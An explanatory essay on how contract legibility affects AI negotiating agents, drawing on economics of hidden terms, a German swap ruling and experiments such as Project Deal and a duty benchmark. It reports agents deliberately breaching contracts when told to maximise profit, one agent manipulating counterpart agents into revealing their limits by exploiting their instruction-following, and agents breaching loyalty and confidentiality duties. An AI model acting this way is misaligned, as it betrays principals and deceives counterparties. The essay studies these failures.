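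The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations but included no conditional terms, although writing them would have taken almost no effort. A ban on such terms would therefore not have affected these agents. In the four less uncertain settings, all nine pairings produced contracts that were mutually beneficial on average. Only three did in one of the two most uncertain settings, and seven did in the other, where the customer valued the food more.

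When the researchers prompted the agents to include contingencies, they did so, but the contracts hardly became more complete or easier to keep. By the researchers' measure, the contracts were already 93.8% complete on average, so there was little left to fill in. But the average probability of keeping them was 90%, which left room for improvement. The agents may have chosen the wrong clauses, since adding a condition is easy but working out which one would help means thinking through the whole season. Tirole emphasises this kind of effort, and being able to produce text easily does not remove it.

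A simple bargaining program, which starts with high demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches, found mutually beneficial contracts even in the most uncertain settings, so neither uncertainty nor private information made good deals impossible. Comparing the program with the language models is a little unfair to the models, because Sajja and colleagues plotted the program's best contracts from many runs against averages of three negotiations for each pair of models.

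### Promises the agents did not keep

The value of a conditional term depends on whether the parties honour it. In the seasonal lease, the café might pay €1,500 after a good season and claim that business was bad. If it did this in one good season out of five, the landlord's good-season average would fall from €2,500 to €2,300. His overall average would fall to €1,900, the least he would accept, leaving him with no gain.

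Sajja and colleagues tested whether agents carry out contracts, separately from how they negotiate them, by giving the agents 180 ready-made contracts and programmed partners. With partners that complied as long as the agent did, the agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Gemini as caterer had the lowest rate. GPT-5.6 Sol as customer had the highest, and it typically withheld the final payment after the food had arrived. A single violation counted as breaking the contract, so GPT-5.6 Sol had this rate even though it complied in 83% of its turns as customer. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate.

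The agents breached their contracts about as often when a cooperative party had a 95% chance of being able to comply as when it had a 55% chance. Adding contingencies also made little difference. The agents often could have complied, so their breaches are not fully explained by one argument for conditional terms, which is that people break rigid contracts because they have no choice and that better contingencies would let them stay within the terms.

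The agents also had no reason to comply, because the researchers had told them to maximise their own gains in a world without courts, reputations or future business. A human tenant in that world might also skip the last month's rent. Telling the agents not to breach, or adding incentives such as repeated dealings, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though it also reduced their profits, substantially for caterers. The high rates therefore don't reliably predict how agents would treat a landlord who can sue, but they show that an instruction to maximise profit can be enough to make an agent break a contract in its principal's name.

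### When an incomplete contract is worse than none

The board game by Wyse and colleagues lets researchers compare formal and natural-language contracts. Each player has coloured chips and must spend one of the matching colour to enter a square, so a player with only red chips needs help to cross blue squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus five for every chip left over. Besides any contract, players can promise during the game to spend chips on each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep those promises.

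Some boards are impossible for either player to finish alone. Without a contract, both players reached the goal on 61% of these boards. With a structured list of squares and payers, which a program enforced, they did so on 79%. With the conversation itself as a natural-language contract, they did so on only 46%, fewer than with no contract.

Lists and natural-language contracts both gave each player cover for about 1.3 squares on average. Players needed two, so they still had to make further deals during the game. Those with a list proposed 3.0 deals per game and accepted 1.4, while those with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players with a natural-language contract turned down a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a list. Wyse and colleagues suggest that natural-language contracts made the models rely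 too heavily on what they had already agreed.

If so, the damage came less from the gaps in the contract than from the players' failure to notice them. Missing squares are easier to spot in a list than in a long conversation. The evidence is thin, since all six models date from 2025, each played against a copy of itself, and most played each board only once. Wyse and colleagues also acknowledge that contracts as precise as the list may do worse when nobody can foresee every outcome. The same caution applies to designs that use mathematical proof to check whether agents keep to formal terms.

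The café's lease has to deal with an uncertain future, but it can still borrow something from the list. The café's agent could put the two rents, the definition of a good season and the few exceptions in a table, then add a line naming the events the lease doesn't cover. If that line includes roadworks, the owner can ask for a clause about them before she signs.

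## How hidden terms and layered conditions move value to one party

A landlord can get more from a tenant than she would knowingly give him only if she signs a term without understanding what it commits her to. He can do this without lying or withholding any of the text, because she may overlook a sentence or misjudge its effect.

### Ways to obscure a cost

The simplest way to move value to one party is to bury the term that does so. A landlord might put a clause making the tenant pay for the roof on page 41 of a lease. Anyone who reads that page will understand the clause, but the landlord is counting on the tenant to stop reading before then. Companies do something similar in their marketing. Gabaix and Laibson point out in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that Hewlett-Packard placed the cost of printing more clicks away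 from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

Even a tenant who reads every word of an agreement may be unable to work out what a formula in it means for them. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, give an extreme example. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is easy, but recovering the two factors from the result is harder, and for a number with 1,000 digits no computer could do it in any plausible time. A seller could therefore offer a bet that pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of some 1,000-digit number. The seller, who made the number by multiplying two others, can estimate what the bet is worth, but a buyer can't, even with the full text and a bank's computers.

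Layered conditions can also hide a cost, as they did in the café's lease. A lease may also refer to something outside itself, such as the landlord's house rules or a published price index. The tenant can then read every word of the lease without seeing everything she is agreeing to, and if the landlord may amend the rules, she can't yet know what they will require. If the lease uses an index, she has to ask who publishes it and which day's figure applies, because a volatile index may be unusually high that day. If software collects the rent, it may calculate a different amount from the one the lease specifies.

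A contract can also let one party make a decision later. Gabaix and Laibson quote a credit card agreement that let Chase, an American bank, allocate customers' payments "in a way that is most favorable or convenient for us". Say a customer moves a $3,000 debt to the card at 0% interest, then buys something for $1,000 at 20% and repays $250 a month. If the bank applies her payments to the interest-free debt first, she owes about $220 in interest on the purchase in the first year. If it applied them to the purchase first, she would owe about $44.

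### A cheaper lease that costs more

Imagine that the landlord's agent gives the shopkeeper a choice of two leases. The plain one costs €2,000 a month for one year. The other starts at €1,900 and has three conditions:

- After the first year, the rent rises by twice the amount by which inflation exceeded 2%.
- If the rent rises, the lease renews for three years unless the tenant objects within ten days.
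- A tenant who leaves early owes all the remaining rent.

If inflation stays at 2% or less, the second lease ends after a year and she has saved €1,200. At 5% inflation, the rent rises by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6%, to €2,014. If she doesn't object in time, she is committed to 36 payments of €2,014, a total of €72,504. If she then has to leave at once, perhaps because the shop is failing, she owes the whole amount.

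If there is a 25% chance of 5% inflation and, independently, a 20% chance that she both misses the deadline and has to leave at once, the expected cost is 0.25 × 0.20 × €72,504, or about €3,625. That exceeds the €1,200 saving by about €2,425, so the cheaper lease leaves her worse off on average, although it has a 95% chance of saving her money.

The clauses have this effect only in combination. For each clause the landlord might remove, the table shows what would happen if the tenant missed the deadline and had to leave after a year of 5% inflation.

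| Clause removed | Effect | What she owes on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | The lease renews and she must pay to the end | €72,504 |
| Rent increase | The rent can't rise, so the lease doesn't renew | Nothing |
| Renewal | The lease ends after the first year | Nothing |
| Payment of remaining rent | The lease renews, but she can leave | Nothing |

Anyone who checks the clauses one at a time will therefore find little to worry about. The rent increase looks especially harmless, since €2,014 is only €14 more than the plain lease costs.

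The example assumes that inflation is either 5% or no higher than 2%, that the renewed rent stays at €2,014, that no court reduces the debt, and that she can pay it. It also assumes that both leases commit her to the first year's rent, so the charge for leaving matters only after renewal. The second lease would be the better deal if the chance that she misses the deadline and leaves were below about 6.6%. But inflation can also ruin shops, and if that chance were 40% in an inflationary year, the expected cost would double to about €7,250.

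The landlord gains everything she loses if he finds another tenant straight away at the same rent, but if the shop stands empty for a year, €24,168 of what she pays only replaces rent he would otherwise have received. A fee for leaving early can be a fair way to cover that risk, but here she must pay for all three years even if he relets the shop the next day.

### Why a more honest landlord may not win her business

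Another landlord could offer the plain lease and warn tenants about the other one. Some economists have argued that competition works like this, because honest sellers have a reason to educate their rivals' customers. Gabaix and Laibson show how this process can fail.

Their theory depends on some customers not thinking about extra charges when they choose a product. Other customers foresee the charges and can avoid them with a little effort. The theory also assumes that sellers can disclose the charges for free, so advertising costs don't explain why they hide them. If every customer were rational, hidden charges would not last, because customers would assume that a hidden price was a high one and firms would do better to reveal their prices.

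Gabaix and Laibson use the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. If a rival offers a room for $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges, a guest who hears the warning can still take the $80 room and avoid the extras. Avoiding them is an inconvenience worth $10 to her, so she pays the equivalent of $90 and still prefers the first hotel. The rival gains nothing by educating her, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

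In this example, all the guests are unaware of the extras at first, and on average they pay what the room costs. If half of them know about the extras and buy none, the hotel earns only $10 per guest from extras and has to charge $90 for the room. The unaware guests then pay $110 in total, and the informed ones pay the equivalent of $100, so they have no reason to prefer either hotel. If fewer than half the guests are unaware, the honest hotel outcompetes the other.

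The same reasoning applies to the shop lease. An alert tenant takes the €1,900 lease, puts the deadline in her calendar and saves €1,200, so she has no reason to prefer the plain lease. The landlord loses €1,200 on her but makes it back from inattentive tenants, each of whom brings him an expected €3,625 if he can always relet the shop at once. He profits overall if more than about a third of his tenants are inattentive. If other landlords copy him and compete for tenants, the rent will fall until his extra profit is gone. Alert tenants then get most of the benefit, and those who miss the deadline gain nothing from the competition.

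Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers often don't know what they will pay. About half the respondents to a British survey said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services, and only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. These findings support the premise that many customers overlook extra charges, but they don't show that the charges survive for the reason the theory gives. The theory also deals mainly with charges that customers can avoid, and a tenant can't always avoid a rent increase.

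### Problems that one side has no reason to mention

Gabaix and Laibson's unaware customers never think about the extras, but Tirole describes people who suspect that a contract has drawbacks and have to spend time or money to find them. They are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". In his model, a buyer and a seller start from a standard contract that may not suit the buyer. Either can look for a better one before signing, and if they don't find it, they can change the contract later at some cost.

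The shopkeeper might want to sell hot food, for instance. There is a 20% chance she'll need an extractor fan that the standard lease forbids, and doing without it would cost her €5,000. The landlord would have allowed it for free before she signed, but changing his plans after she signs would cost him €1,000. Allowing the fan would still bring a net gain of €4,000. If they split this equally, she pays him €3,000, of which €1,000 covers his costs and €2,000 is profit.

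If the landlord thought of the fan before she did, he has a reason to keep quiet. Offering her a clause about it would show her that she needs one, and he couldn't then charge her for the idea. Tirole calls the mention of a better contract an "eye-opener" for this reason. If the landlord waits, he can expect to make €2,000. The theory can therefore explain why a party leaves a problem in a contract without saying anything false about it.

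It also gives a reason not to look for every problem. Before signing, the fan costs the shopkeeper an expected €600 (20% of €3,000), so she might pay an adviser nearly that much to find out. But she and the landlord together stand to lose only €200 (20% of €1,000), because the other €400 is a payment from her to him. Tirole concludes that people can put too much effort into completing a contract, or too little. A landlord who expects to profit later may also ask for less rent at the start, which returns some of the money to the tenant and gives her less reason to investigate.

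Tirole also finds that each party tends to look for problems that would hurt itself, so the shopkeeper shouldn't count on the landlord to find hers, even if he is willing to answer questions. Tirole adds that competition among sellers before the contract need not reduce the effort spent on searching.

### Rigging that buyers can't detect

In both of these theories, a buyer who works hard enough can find the trap, but Arora and colleagues describe financial products where this may not be possible. A bank holds many loans and knows that some are worthless. It groups the loans into products called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sells these to investors. In the simplest version, each product pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

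Suppose a bank sells 1,000 products, each containing 100 loans. As in Arora and colleagues' example, an ordinary loan has a 50% chance of defaulting and a bad one always defaults. A product fails if more than 65 of its loans default, and 3,000 of the 100,000 loans are bad. If the bank spreads the loans at random, each product will have about three bad ones, and only about two of the 1,000 products will fail. If it puts 30 bad loans into each of 100 products, about 45 of those will fail. The bank sells the same loans in both cases, but concentrating the bad ones saves it more than 40 payments.

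Investors can see which loans are in which product, but they don't know which loans are bad. To find out, they would have to look for a group of loans that turns up together suspiciously often. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group, but there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 types of loan from 1,000.

Arora and colleagues assume that for large collections within certain limits, no practical algorithm can tell a rigged arrangement from a random one, but nobody has proved this. By "practical" they mean that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The assumption is consistent with the best algorithms known when they wrote, and other researchers had proposed basing cryptography on a similar problem, but a better algorithm would weaken the result. The example of 1,000 products above shows only why rigging is profitable,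 since a collection that small might be easy to check.

Their results also show how much the damage depends on the design. Suppose a bank packs N types of loan, of which about n are bad, into M products of D loans each. Without any products, the bad loans would cost buyers n units of value. If the bank packs them at random, the cost falls to roughly n × N/(M√D). If it rigs the products, which buyers can't detect, the cost is roughly n × √(N/M). With 10,000 types of loan in 2,500 products of 1,600 loans each, and ignoring constant factors, random packing cuts the cost to a tenth of n, while rigging raises it to 2n.

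Rigging does much less harm if the products lose value gradually instead of all at once. With the same numbers, the cost is then about n/400 if the bank is honest and n/20 if it isn't. The shop lease has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing products, since objecting on the eleventh day instead of the tenth could cost the tenant €72,504. If the charge for leaving covered only the months until the landlord found a new tenant, he would gain far less from her mistake.

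None of this proves that banks rigged their products before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may be hard to test against historical data, partly because buyers in some versions of the model couldn't prove the rigging even after losing money. They also show that, in the simple setting they study, sellers could make tamper-proof products.

### A bet on interest rates

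An interest-rate contract from 2005 is a clear real example of layered conditions. The details come from a judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, *Bankenhaftung aus Anlageberatung*, XI ZR 33/10, 22 March 2011). According to DW's *Costly precedent?* (2011), the parties were Deutsche Bank and Ille Papier Service, a company that sells washroom hygiene products.

The company wanted to reduce its interest costs, and the bank recommended a "CMS spread ladder swap". Each side would pay the other interest on a notional €2 million for five years, with only the difference changing hands. The bank would pay 3% a year. The company would pay 1.5% in the first year and then a rate reset every six months:

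new rate = previous rate + 3 × (threshold − spread)

The spread was the gap between a ten-year and a two-year interest rate. It was 1.02 percentage points when the bank gave its advice, and the bank expected it to widen. The threshold started at 1 percentage point and fell in steps to 0.55, which favoured the company. The company's rate could not go below zero.

If the spread had stayed at 1.02 points, the company would have gained about €230,000 over the five years. If it had dropped to 0.5 points and stayed there, the company's rate would have risen from 3% in the first variable period to 8.1% in the last, and the company would have lost about €237,000 in total. With a spread of zero, the final rate would have been 20.1% and the loss about €777,000. Each new rate started from the previous one, so a low spread in one period also raised the company's payments in later periods. The company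 could gain at most €270,000, but its losses had no limit.

The spread began to fall in the autumn of 2005, and in January 2007 the company paid €566,850 to end the contract. The court awarded the company €541,074 in damages plus interest.

The bank had disclosed the formula, and its presentation had called the possible loss "theoretically unlimited". But it did not tell the company that it had designed the contract to have a negative market value for the company from the start, by about 4% of the notional amount, or €80,000. It then made offsetting trades with others, which turned this advantage into an immediate profit, whatever happened to the spread later.

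The court ruled that the bank should have disclosed the €80,000, because it showed that the bank had a serious conflict of interest as both the client's adviser and the other side of the bet. The judges also said that following the steps of the calculation was nowhere near enough to understand the risk, and that the client needed essentially the same knowledge of it as the bank. They didn't decide whether the bank had met that standard, since the failure to disclose was enough to decide the case. The company's managing director admitted he had signed without understanding the model, but the court refused to reduce the damages for that, reasoning that a client is normally entitled to trust his adviser.

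This duty came from the bank's role as an adviser, so the ruling gives little guidance on what a landlord owes a tenant he isn't advising. The court also accepted that a bank normally need not tell clients that it profits from its own products. According to Allen & Overy's *Bank must disclose initial negative market value of swaps in two-party scenarios*, the court later held that a bank must also disclose a negative starting value on simpler swaps when it both advises the client and takes the other side. Reed Smith's *New decision on banks' duties re interest rate swaps* (2016) reports that, in a case brought by a municipality, the court said judges must also consider evidence that the client already knew about the negative value.

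A single contract can't show how common such designs are. Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, studied a large number of investment products that banks sold to European households. Products with higher headline rates tended to be more complex and to earn the banks larger mark-ups. The headline rate is what the investor gets if things go well, like the €1,900 the shopkeeper pays if nothing goes wrong. This fits the theory that sellers attract customers with a good headline figure and recover the cost through the conditions, but it doesn't show that any particular customer misunderstood what she had bought.

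### Reputation and expert buyers

A landlord who ruins his tenants should eventually find it hard to attract new ones. Gabaix and Laibson mention the researchers Ayres and Nalebuff, who think that some firms with high extra charges are short-sighted and would earn more by building a good reputation. But if the landlord in the lease example let forty shops on the same terms, nobody would suffer in three years out of four, and his tenants would recommend him for his low rents. In a year of 5% inflation, about eight of the forty would owe him a total of €580,000. By the time prospective tenants heard about it, he could already have collected as much of the money as those eight could pay.

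Reputation also works better when people can tell bad faith from bad luck. The company that lost money on the swap could see that interest rates had moved against it, and a tenant who misses a deadline may blame herself. The swaps did eventually cause the banks trouble, but only years after the contracts were signed. Jansen (2011), in *Passion to Inform*, describes many lawsuits after companies and local authorities suffered heavy losses, and the company's lawyer expected claims to total €1 billion.

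Experts can help their clients if they have the relevant knowledge. Anyone who knew how to value the swap could have told the company about the €80,000, and an accountant could work out the shop lease in a few minutes. Other expertise is less useful. One of the company's representatives had a degree in economics, but the court did not accept that she therefore knew the risks of this contract. Judges also had trouble assessing the risks. Jansen notes that seven of eleven earlier appeal decisions had favoured the banks, and that some courts had failed to distinguish between solving the formula and working out the risk over five years.

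A few expert buyers cannot be relied on to protect everyone else from charges that experts can avoid. The argument that they protect everyone is that a seller has to offer terms they will accept. But in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, the expert accepts the terms because the guests who pay those charges fund her discount.

### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic of the shop lease is the same whether a lawyer or an AI agent writes it. An agent that reads the three clauses together could easily do the calculation, but only if it knew roughly how likely the shopkeeper was to miss a deadline and have to leave. It wouldn't have learned that from a ten-minute interview about rent and floor space. If its mandate is only "rent up to €2,100", it has every reason to prefer a lease at €1,900 to one at €2,000.

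Gabaix and Laibson's theory suggests that agents could end hidden charges if they made nearly all customers aware of them. If only some people had such agents, everyone else could be worse off. In the hotel example, avoiding the extras cost an informed guest $10 in inconvenience, and hidden charges survived as long as more than half the guests were unaware. If an agent cut that cost to $1, the charges would survive as long as more than one guest in twenty was unaware. Nobody knows whether real markets with AI agents would behave as they do in the model.

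Tirole's theory applies to AI agents with one change. Agents make it easier for both sides to look for problems, but a landlord's agent that negotiates the same lease hundreds of times can reuse what it learns, while the shopkeeper's agent may negotiate only one. An agent that serves many tenants could close much of that gap. It is unclear which side would gain more.

The hardness result applies to an AI system as much as to any other computer. A dishonest landlord can't rely on it, because three yes-or-no conditions make only eight combinations and a machine can check them all. A firm whose agents make hundreds of deals a day with the same supplier is more like the investors in Arora and colleagues' example. The supplier might spread bad goods across the deals in a way that no check of individual contracts would reveal. But the hardness result covers particular kinds of financial products,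 and nobody has shown that ordinary supply contracts have the same structure.

The idea that agents would come up with traps like the shop lease on their own is also conjecture. An agent that tried many combinations of clauses and kept the ones that brought in the most money could arrive at this lease without anyone asking for it. The landlord might then profit from a trap that he hadn't noticed either. The German court could hold the bank responsible partly because the bank had deliberately built the €80,000 into the contract, so a landlord who didn't know about the trap would have a much better excuse.

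## What experiments with negotiating agents have found

No one yet knows whether AI agents would invent a trap like the three-clause lease, or fall into one. Researchers have mostly tested simpler things, such as whether an agent gets a good price, learns what its principal wants and keeps her secrets. Their results still matter for legibility, because many of the agreements in these experiments were as clear as agreements can be, and some people still did worse than they could have.

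### One office market, run four times

In Project Deal, agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic gave each volunteer a $100 budget and asked what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then advertised and haggled in the company's chat system. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers later met to hand over the goods.

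Those deals came from one of four markets that ran at the same time with the same people and belongings. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

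Across the 782 transactions in the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a person about an eighth of the price. Each participant in the real market made five or six deals, counting purchases and sales, so the difference would have come to about $14 a person.

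People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Someone whose bicycle doesn't sell can't tell whether another agent would have sold it.

Anthropic cautions that the price estimates might be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, because the trades that took place weren't determined at random. Some of the raw averages need even more caution because the deals being compared probably involved different goods. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, and that $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model estimated from sales of identical items. The traders were also colleagues spending their employer's money, so they had less reason than strangers to drive a hard bargain.

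### What the participants noticed

After the trading, 61 of the 69 participants started a survey and 52 finished it. They saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, but they didn't yet know which market was real or how the markets differed. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

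Those two averages don't establish this. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Suppose 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, and every participant could see what a strong agent had achieved. Deals in which Opus sold might then score 5, because the buyer had paid too much, and deals in which Opus bought might score 3. If Opus sold as often as it bought, its average would be 4. Haiku's deals would score 3 and 5, which also average 4, even though everybody had noticed the difference between the models.

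If the ends of the scale stood for "me" and "the other person", a general feeling of disadvantage would move the average to one side, though opposite complaints would still cancel out. An average near 4 shows that participants didn't think one side had consistently cheated the other. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would be more informative. Even then, fairness is an imprecise measure of how good a bargain is, because the owner of a broken bicycle might consider both $38 and $65 fair.

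People also rated their satisfaction with each deal in the survey, and these ratings can't cancel out in the same way. Opus deals scored about 0.2 points higher out of 7. If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model affected satisfaction.

In a final question, participants ranked the four bundles of goods they had bought and sold. Opus had represented 28 of them in one mixed market, and Haiku had represented the same 28 in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus bundle and eleven preferred the Haiku bundle. This is compatible with people being unable to tell the difference, but 28 people are too few to establish whether they can. If 60% of all people preferred the Opus bundle, a sample of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 15% of the time.

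The eleven may not have been mistaken, since they were ranking whole bundles, and a bundle might contain something they particularly wanted even if they overpaid for it. The evidence that Haiku got worse prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the people it represented didn't notice.

### A clear price can be a poor one

Even so, a person could easily miss a loss like this. A typical deal exchanged one object for one sum of money, so anyone could tell what she was getting and what she owed. If the bicycle's owner had been asked to approve the sale, she would have compared $38 with the lowest price she would take. To see the loss, she would have had to compare it with the $65 another agent could have got, and that figure was not in the agreement.

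Anthropic knew about the $65 because it had sold the same bicycle several times. The shopkeeper will sign only one lease for her premises, so she has no second result to compare it with, and she can read every clause and still not find out that her agent bargained badly. A firm that closes 300 similar deals a day can find this out without reading any of them, by giving some of the work to a different agent and comparing the average prices.

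Zhu, Sun and colleagues also tested agents that bargain over consumer goods, in a 2025 study whose conclusions about model size Anthropic considers similar to its own. According to Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the two sides' agents had been equally capable. On a $1,000 phone that is $20. Project Deal's gap was about six times as large in proportion, perhaps because a new phone has a well-known price and a colleague's lab-grown ruby doesn't. (Opus sold the ruby for $65, Haiku for $35.)

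Stanford HAI also describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. Any buyer would spot that error as soon as she saw the price, and a spending limit enforced by software, like the one Walmart has announced, would have prevented it. Neither safeguard would help with a $20 overpayment within her budget.

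### Good trading for the wrong book

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, separates two reasons an agent may serve someone badly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another and haggled over them. Each participant also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare their ranking with their agent's.

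Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents' 61% match with their principals' rankings means that they ordered 27 or 28 pairs correctly, against 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and it may be, but an agent needs to be more accurate than that to trade well. Suppose two agents swap books whenever each thinks its own principal would gain. If each is right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, both principals gain from only 37% of swaps (0.61 × 0.61), and both lose from 15%. The losses would be smaller if the agents mostly confused books that their principals liked about equally.

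This fits Anthropic's own diagnosis that the agents traded well but didn't know enough about the people they represented, which was the main reason the market fell short. Earlier, in Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

A principal can correct that kind of mistake in seconds if the agent asks her first. She knows which snowboard she has and which book she would rather read, even if she never mentioned it in the interview. Approval before the deal would therefore have helped the owner of the snowboard, who had the information his agent lacked, much more than the owner of the bicycle, who knew no more than her agent about what a better negotiator could get. If the shopkeeper has to approve a lease, she can reject a shop on the wrong street, but a rent that is €50 too high will look acceptable to her.

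### How much instructions can do

Telling agents how to bargain made little difference to the results in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect, and buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. The agents could follow even unusual instructions faithfully. One talked like a cowboy down on his luck for the whole experiment because the person it represented had asked it to.

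In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected outcomes more than the instructions did. A principal who writes a careful mandate may therefore still get a worse deal than someone with a better model, and she couldn't tell this from reading the mandate.

Instructions mattered a good deal in a much larger experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and a job offer. This first account covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the paper later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh (*The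 surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. All the agents ran on one model, so the differences between them had to come mainly from their prompts, which the contestants had several days to test and refine. Most people will give an agent instructions closer to the few sentences that Anthropic's employees gave in an interview.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertive and self-interested behaviour. When several terms were open, as in the rental, warm agents earned more points for their own side and created more value in total because they reached more deals. In talks that ended in agreement, warm agents got less than cold ones, and dominant agents got more than submissive ones.

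This pattern can mislead a principal who looks only at signed agreements. Suppose two agents each conduct 100 negotiations. A dominant agent closes 50 and earns 70 points per agreement, while a warm agent closes 80 and earns 50 points per agreement. The dominant agent's agreements look better, but it earns 3,500 points in total and the warm agent earns 4,000. The principal would choose the wrong agent because the failed negotiations left no agreements to examine. Aggression could also bring higher total gains, as Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*. In their games, programs that followed the rules of probability made aggressive proposals and had many of them rejected, yet they gained more than either humans or language models.

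The results on warmth are correlations. Contestants chose their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth might matter less when power is very unequal, since a party with poor alternatives may keep talking to a rude counterpart. A tenant who has to find premises by the end of the month is in that position.

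The best all-round agent analysed its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before making an offer, and took precautions to hide this analysis from the other side. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and did better than 93% of agents at claiming value for itself, yet it received higher ratings from its counterparts than 97% of agents did. The counterparts may have had good reason to be pleased, because it was also better than 99% of agents at increasing the two sides' total gain. But their ratings can't show how much more they could have gained. The raters were also AI agents, though Vaccaro and colleagues found that their ratings correlated moderately with humans' ratings.

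The agent that claimed the most value for itself manipulated other agents into revealing their bargaining positions. This worked because language models are built to follow instructions and don't always distinguish their principal's instructions from someone else's. Its counterparts rated it among the worst in the competition. Walsh points out that a human negotiator would probably have recognised the request as inappropriate. A principal who read only the resulting contract would see the price but not how the other side had obtained it.

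### Deals that breach a duty

The law judges a human representative partly by how she treats the person she represents. A solicitor who tells the landlord her client's maximum rent has failed in her duty even if they sign a lease the next day. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turns five such duties from American agency law into automatic checks on AI agents:

- Loyalty: the agent must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit.
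- Obedience: it must stay within its authority and ask when its instructions require it to.
- Confidentiality: it must not reveal her limit, her weaknesses or sensitive facts about her.
- Candour: it must not make false claims on her behalf.
- Diligence: it must pursue the remedies available to her if the other side stonewalls.

The resulting test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, consists of 252 situations such as refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits. Each has seven versions, in which the counterparty uses different tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable agreement exists and the right outcome is to walk away.

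The counterparty is a program that makes offers by fixed rules. Suppose a customer wants a refund and would accept $120. The program might open at $100 with a hidden maximum of $200, and close 30% of the gap between its current offer and that maximum each time the agent refuses. Its next offers would be $130, $151 and about $166. If the agent produces a receipt that the program recognises, the hidden maximum rises. If the agent mentions that the customer would settle for $120, the program offers $120 and doesn't change that offer.

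An agent negotiating with another language model might do well only because its opponent was careless. The fixed rules remove this luck and let Liu repeat a negotiation with one sentence added, to measure how much that sentence reduces the principal's gain. He did this first with simple hand-written agents. In the table, a gain of 0 means the principal got no more than her limit, and 1 means she got as much as a faithful agent could have obtained.

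| Agent | Reached a deal | Average gain | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 82% | 0.70 | 92% |
| The same program, stating its limit | 60% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Program that accepts the first offer | 100% | −1.48 | 0% |
| Best language model (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) | 82% | 0.32 | 75% |
| One of the weakest (Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B) | 44% | −0.01 | 6% |

The program that takes every first offer closed a deal every time, but in 99% of scenarios it accepted terms below its principal's limit. The difference between the careful program and the best language model is less extreme but more worrying in practice. They reached deals equally often, but the language model secured less than half as much of the available gain. A person told only that a deal was done couldn't tell which of the two had represented her.

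Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. The models reached 13,755 agreements and breached at least one of the three main duties in 48% of them, with rates for individual models between 18% and 96%. Models that closed more deals were generally also more faithful, so the deal rate is some help in choosing an agent, but a high rate doesn't guarantee that any particular agreement is faithful.

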